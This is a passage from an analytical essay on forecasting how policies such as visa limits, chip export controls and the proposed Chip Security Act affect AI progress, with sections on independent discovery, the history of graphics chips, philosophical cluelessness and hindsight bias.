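Totals are easier to forecast than individual cases because some of the errors average out. If 100 similar companies respond to a visa rule unpredictably and independently, the percentage error in the total is about a tenth of that for one company. The error shrinks less if the companies copy one another.

A policy that stops one researcher may barely delay a discovery if others are close to the same idea. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that different people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any one inventor, although nobody can know it in advance. Merton added in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that enough researchers also have to be paying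 attention to the problem.

A list of examples shows that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to their current project, which implies a rate of about 2.5% over a whole project. A study of protein structures found a rate of 2.9%. For US patents, the rate was about 0.02%, even counting every official dispute over who invented something first as a simultaneous discovery.

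If a rival has a 2–3% chance each year of publishing an idea that someone else has dropped, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years. Clancy warns that this calculation treats all ideas alike, and finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big.

If a policy removes one researcher, the delay to progress depends on how likely others are to make the same discovery. With a constant yearly chance of rediscovery, the average wait is one divided by that chance, or 40 years if the chance is 2.5% and two years if it is 50%. Work on large AI models is probably closer to the second case, because many rich labs are trying to solve the same problems. Neural-network research in the 1990s may have been closer to the first.

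Policies that separate researchers may also change what they discover. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had studied such problems extensively. Chip controls and visa limits could divide AI research in the same way, though the separation is far from complete because Chinese labs publish so many of their models.

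### The earlier cases compared

The table applies the first six questions to the earlier cases, with each question worded so that "yes" always makes a forecast easier. The answer to the seventh depends on what the forecaster is asked, so the last column shows which forecasts were possible and which weren't.

| Case | Bottleneck? | Few substitutes? | One main path? | Short lag? | Measurable steps? | Past cases? | What could be forecast |
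|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster grid connections | partly | partly | mostly | no | yes | some | Early steps, but not the effect on AI |
| US subsidies for fabs | yes | no | mostly | no | yes | some | Opening dates, but not the scale of investment |
| Chip export controls | yes | for machines, not for labs | no | partly | yes | few | A lead in chips, but not how little it widened the gap in models |
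| Embryo selection | no | no | no | no | yes | none | No effect before the late 2040s, but not the sign afterwards |
| Neuroscience | no | no | yes | varies | few | some | That it helps, but not when |
| H-1B limits | partly | no | for the US–China gap | yes | yes | now yes | Jobs moving abroad, but not the effect on AI research |
| Research programmes | no | no | mostly | no | few | some | That funding helps, but not which programme will succeed |
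| Economic growth | no | no | for AI's pace | partly | yes | some | Faster AI, but not whether safety gains more |

Counting the yeses would be misleading, since embryo selection does badly on nearly every question but its long lag still allows one of the safest forecasts in the table. The most useful single question is probably whether good substitutes exist. Export controls are the clearest example. Forecasters did well on Huawei, which had no good replacement for EUV machines, and much worse on Chinese labs, which had several ways to make up for missing chips.

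### Would the questions have worked for video-game chips?

A graphics chip computes the colours of millions of pixels at once, so it contains many simple processors that do the same arithmetic in parallel. Training a neural network requires the same kind of arithmetic. Video-game players paid for the chips' development, and the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest was trained on two ordinary gaming cards. This chain from games to AI was not one of the cases that suggested the seven questions.

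In 1999, when Nvidia launched what it called the first GPU (graphics processing unit), a forecaster would have struggled to predict whether the games boom would speed up AI. Most AI researchers didn't think a lack of computing power was holding neural networks back, so the boom didn't seem to ease a bottleneck. Ordinary processors were improving quickly and looked like a good substitute. The best precedent was also misleading, since Japan's special AI machines had lost to ordinary computers. The forecaster could have said little more than that cheaper parallel arithmetic was unlikely to slow AI down.

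Five years later, some of the links were measurable. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung reported running a neural network about 20 times faster on a graphics chip. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its chips for calculations other than graphics. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported training networks on graphics chips up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor. By then, a forecaster could have been confident that people who trained large neural networks would use graphics chips, though it was still uncertain whether such networks would beat other methods.

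The size of the effect is still unclear. In 2010 Intel researchers compared a graphics chip with an ordinary processor on a range of tasks and found that the graphics chip was only 2.5 times faster on average. Intel had an interest in this result because it sold the ordinary processors, but many comparisons had used poorly optimised software. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, they would have taken about 12 years to become 70 times faster and less than three to become 2.5 times faster. Rich companies could also have used more processors, as Google did in 2012 when it trained a very large network on 16,000 processor cores. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

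A policy on games would have been even harder to connect to AI. China banned game consoles in 2000, and many players used PCs instead. Consoles and PCs both need graphics chips, so even the ban's effect on sales of these chips could have been positive or negative.

The seven questions do only moderately well on this test. They would have justified uncertainty in 1999 about whether researchers would use the chips, and confidence in 2009 that they would. But for years people would have answered the question about bottlenecks wrongly, because few knew what held neural networks back. Anyone who relied on that answer would have expected games to have almost no effect on AI. The questions help to judge a chain someone has already thought of, but are much less useful for discovering one.

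### A forecast about chip tracking

The Chip Security Act, a US plan to track exported AI chips, lets us test predictions without hindsight, because in early December 2026 it had become likely to pass but was not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last congressional leader whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad, or of monitoring stocks of them, to keep them out of China.

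Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible ways to track chips: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. To use signals, a server can send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China, unless someone has copied its secret key to another device.

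The effect of the Chip Security Act depends heavily on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version from March that would accept "periodic" audits, and objects that a smuggler could prepare for an audit they expected. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the March version 42 to 0. That version didn't require companies to build tracking or remote shut-off into their chips, and it let Commerce grant exemptions to protect American competitiveness.

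The technical question looks easier to answer than it did in March, when the industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, Newsroom America reports. Eastland adds that Nvidia will now require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips.

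The Act's progress through Congress was harder to foresee. A smuggling prosecution involving billions of dollars' worth of chips came shortly before the committee vote (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In November, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive led both parties to push for stricter controls (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nobody analysing the bill when it appeared in May 2025 could have predicted that.

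If the Act passes and Commerce requires signals from the chips, the main effect is clear. Smuggling becomes riskier, so fewer chips reach Chinese labs. There is a lot of smuggling to stop, since *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. But the labs have substitutes, including Huawei's chips, and the law can't affect chips already in China. The March version gave Commerce a year to act. If that deadline survives and the president signs the bill this month, the requirement must begin by December 2027. By then AI may have taken over AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks will probably happen during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down.

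The effect on Chinese models should be small. If smuggled chips provide between 10% and 30% of Chinese labs' compute and tracking eventually removes half of that, the delay formula gives a delay of between six days and six weeks, before the labs adapt. The effect on the worldwide pace of AI should be smaller still, because Nvidia's chips are scarce and it can sell other customers the ones smugglers would have bought.

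If Commerce requires signals, this forecast implies that the premium Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips over the normal price should be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026. (Buyers may stockpile in 2027, so that year is a poor baseline.) If the premium falls while the labs are still short of compute, the forecast has the direction of the effect wrong. A rise would be weaker evidence for the forecast, because the same defence bill would also restrict sales of advanced chips to China and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and either restriction could raise the price.

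The best Chinese models are now at most nine months behind American ones. The prediction about size would be wrong if that gap were more than 18 months by the end of 2028 and people at the labs mainly blamed the loss of smuggled chips. If nobody outside the US government can tell by then whether smuggling has risen or fallen, the assumption that the intermediate steps were measurable was wrong.

### Cluelessness

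A more fundamental objection is that unforeseen effects may outweigh all the foreseen ones. The philosopher James Lenman made this argument in 2000 against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (Shiller, 2020) retells his example, in which a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman about 2,100 years ago, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Many ordinary acts affect who is born later, and those people's acts affect others. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarises the argument as saying that an act's foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of the total.

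*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) shows that a policy's unforeseen effects don't fully cancel out. Suppose a policy has a foreseen benefit of 10 units and 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. Many of these cancel, but their total still has a standard deviation of 100, so the policy has only a 54% chance of doing more good than harm.

Greaves nevertheless thinks this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The unforeseen effects therefore add nothing to the expected result, which is still 10 in the example. Lenman objected to treating possibilities as equally likely just because no evidence favours one over another, since the probabilities can depend on how one divides the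 possibilities. A book of unknown colour has a 50% chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller chance if each colour is a separate option. Greaves accepts that the general rule fails, but argues that some version of it must be right for coins and medical trials, and that helping the old lady is a similar case.

Shiller doubts that most acts have such large effects, provided that some events are truly random. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle doesn't change the odds of drawing any card. In the same way, the bandit may have changed the chance that Hitler himself would be born without changing the chance of someone like him. Simultaneous discovery suggests that refusing one student a visa may likewise change who makes an AI discovery more than whether anyone makes it.

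Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to expect good unforeseen effects from an act, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that hands out mosquito nets. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they balance.

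Friederich attributes the difference to how much a cause's effects depend on its surroundings. Helping the old lady across the road affects who is born only if thousands of other details stay exactly as they are, whereas a larger population has its effects in a wide range of circumstances. Most chains in AI policy are of the second kind. Export controls deprive labs of chips and encourage a rival chip industry under many conditions, so a forecaster can't assume that their net effect is equally likely to go either way just because there are arguments for both.

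Some philosophers think people can still learn enough to act. Joanna Burch-Brown argued in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that certain patterns of action tend to have better results, even if no one can know the results of a single act. Friederich points out that systematic effects can be studied. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined four ways mosquito nets might do harm, such as making mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefit. But such effects are much harder to study when a policy has no track record. Friederich thinks that attempts to shape the distant future are especially likely to backfire. For example, a safety-minded company that tries to lead in AI might cause people to build dangerous AI sooner.

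Another response is to set aside the effects one is clueless about. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) compares giving to a malaria charity with granting a sick child's wish. Saving the child from malaria is worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, but saving lives might also exhaust natural resources. If the chance of that is anywhere from 30% to 80%, the total value is between −60 and 15 for the malaria donation and 6 for the wish, so neither is clearly better. If one leaves out the effect on resources, the malaria donation is much better. A government could likewise leave out a grid reform's uncertain effect on AI and judge the reform by its effect on electricity bills and blackouts.

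The main objection to this method is that it can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who followed it carelessly could pay for a series of swaps and end up with what they started with. Kollin and colleagues propose a version for sequences of choices that avoids this. Other philosophers are less optimistic. According to its abstract on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maximal Cluelessness* concludes that no compelling decision theory fits both the depth of our uncertainty and a focus on the long term. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

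Cluelessness about the far future is a much stronger objection to judging whether a policy is good than to forecasting what it does to AI by a given date. Whether a visa rule slows AI before 2030 doesn't depend on who becomes a dictator in the twenty-second century. But a government that wants to slow or speed up AI for the sake of future generations also has to judge whether doing so would benefit them, which is harder.

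### Hindsight

The seven questions came from cases whose results, where there were any, were already known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely than people who weren't told did. The same bias could affect the table, because it is easy to write that Chinese labs had many substitutes after watching them use those substitutes.

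Eight cases are also too few to choose among seven questions. If each case were simply a success or a failure and a coin toss decided each answer, there would still be a 22% chance that at least one question correctly sorted seven or more of the eight cases.

Another problem is that the table leaves out policies whose effects on AI nobody has traced. A similar table made in 2005 would have left out video games for the same reason. A better test would take several dozen old policies, give forecasters only documents written before each one began, and ask them to answer the seven questions before predicting the results.
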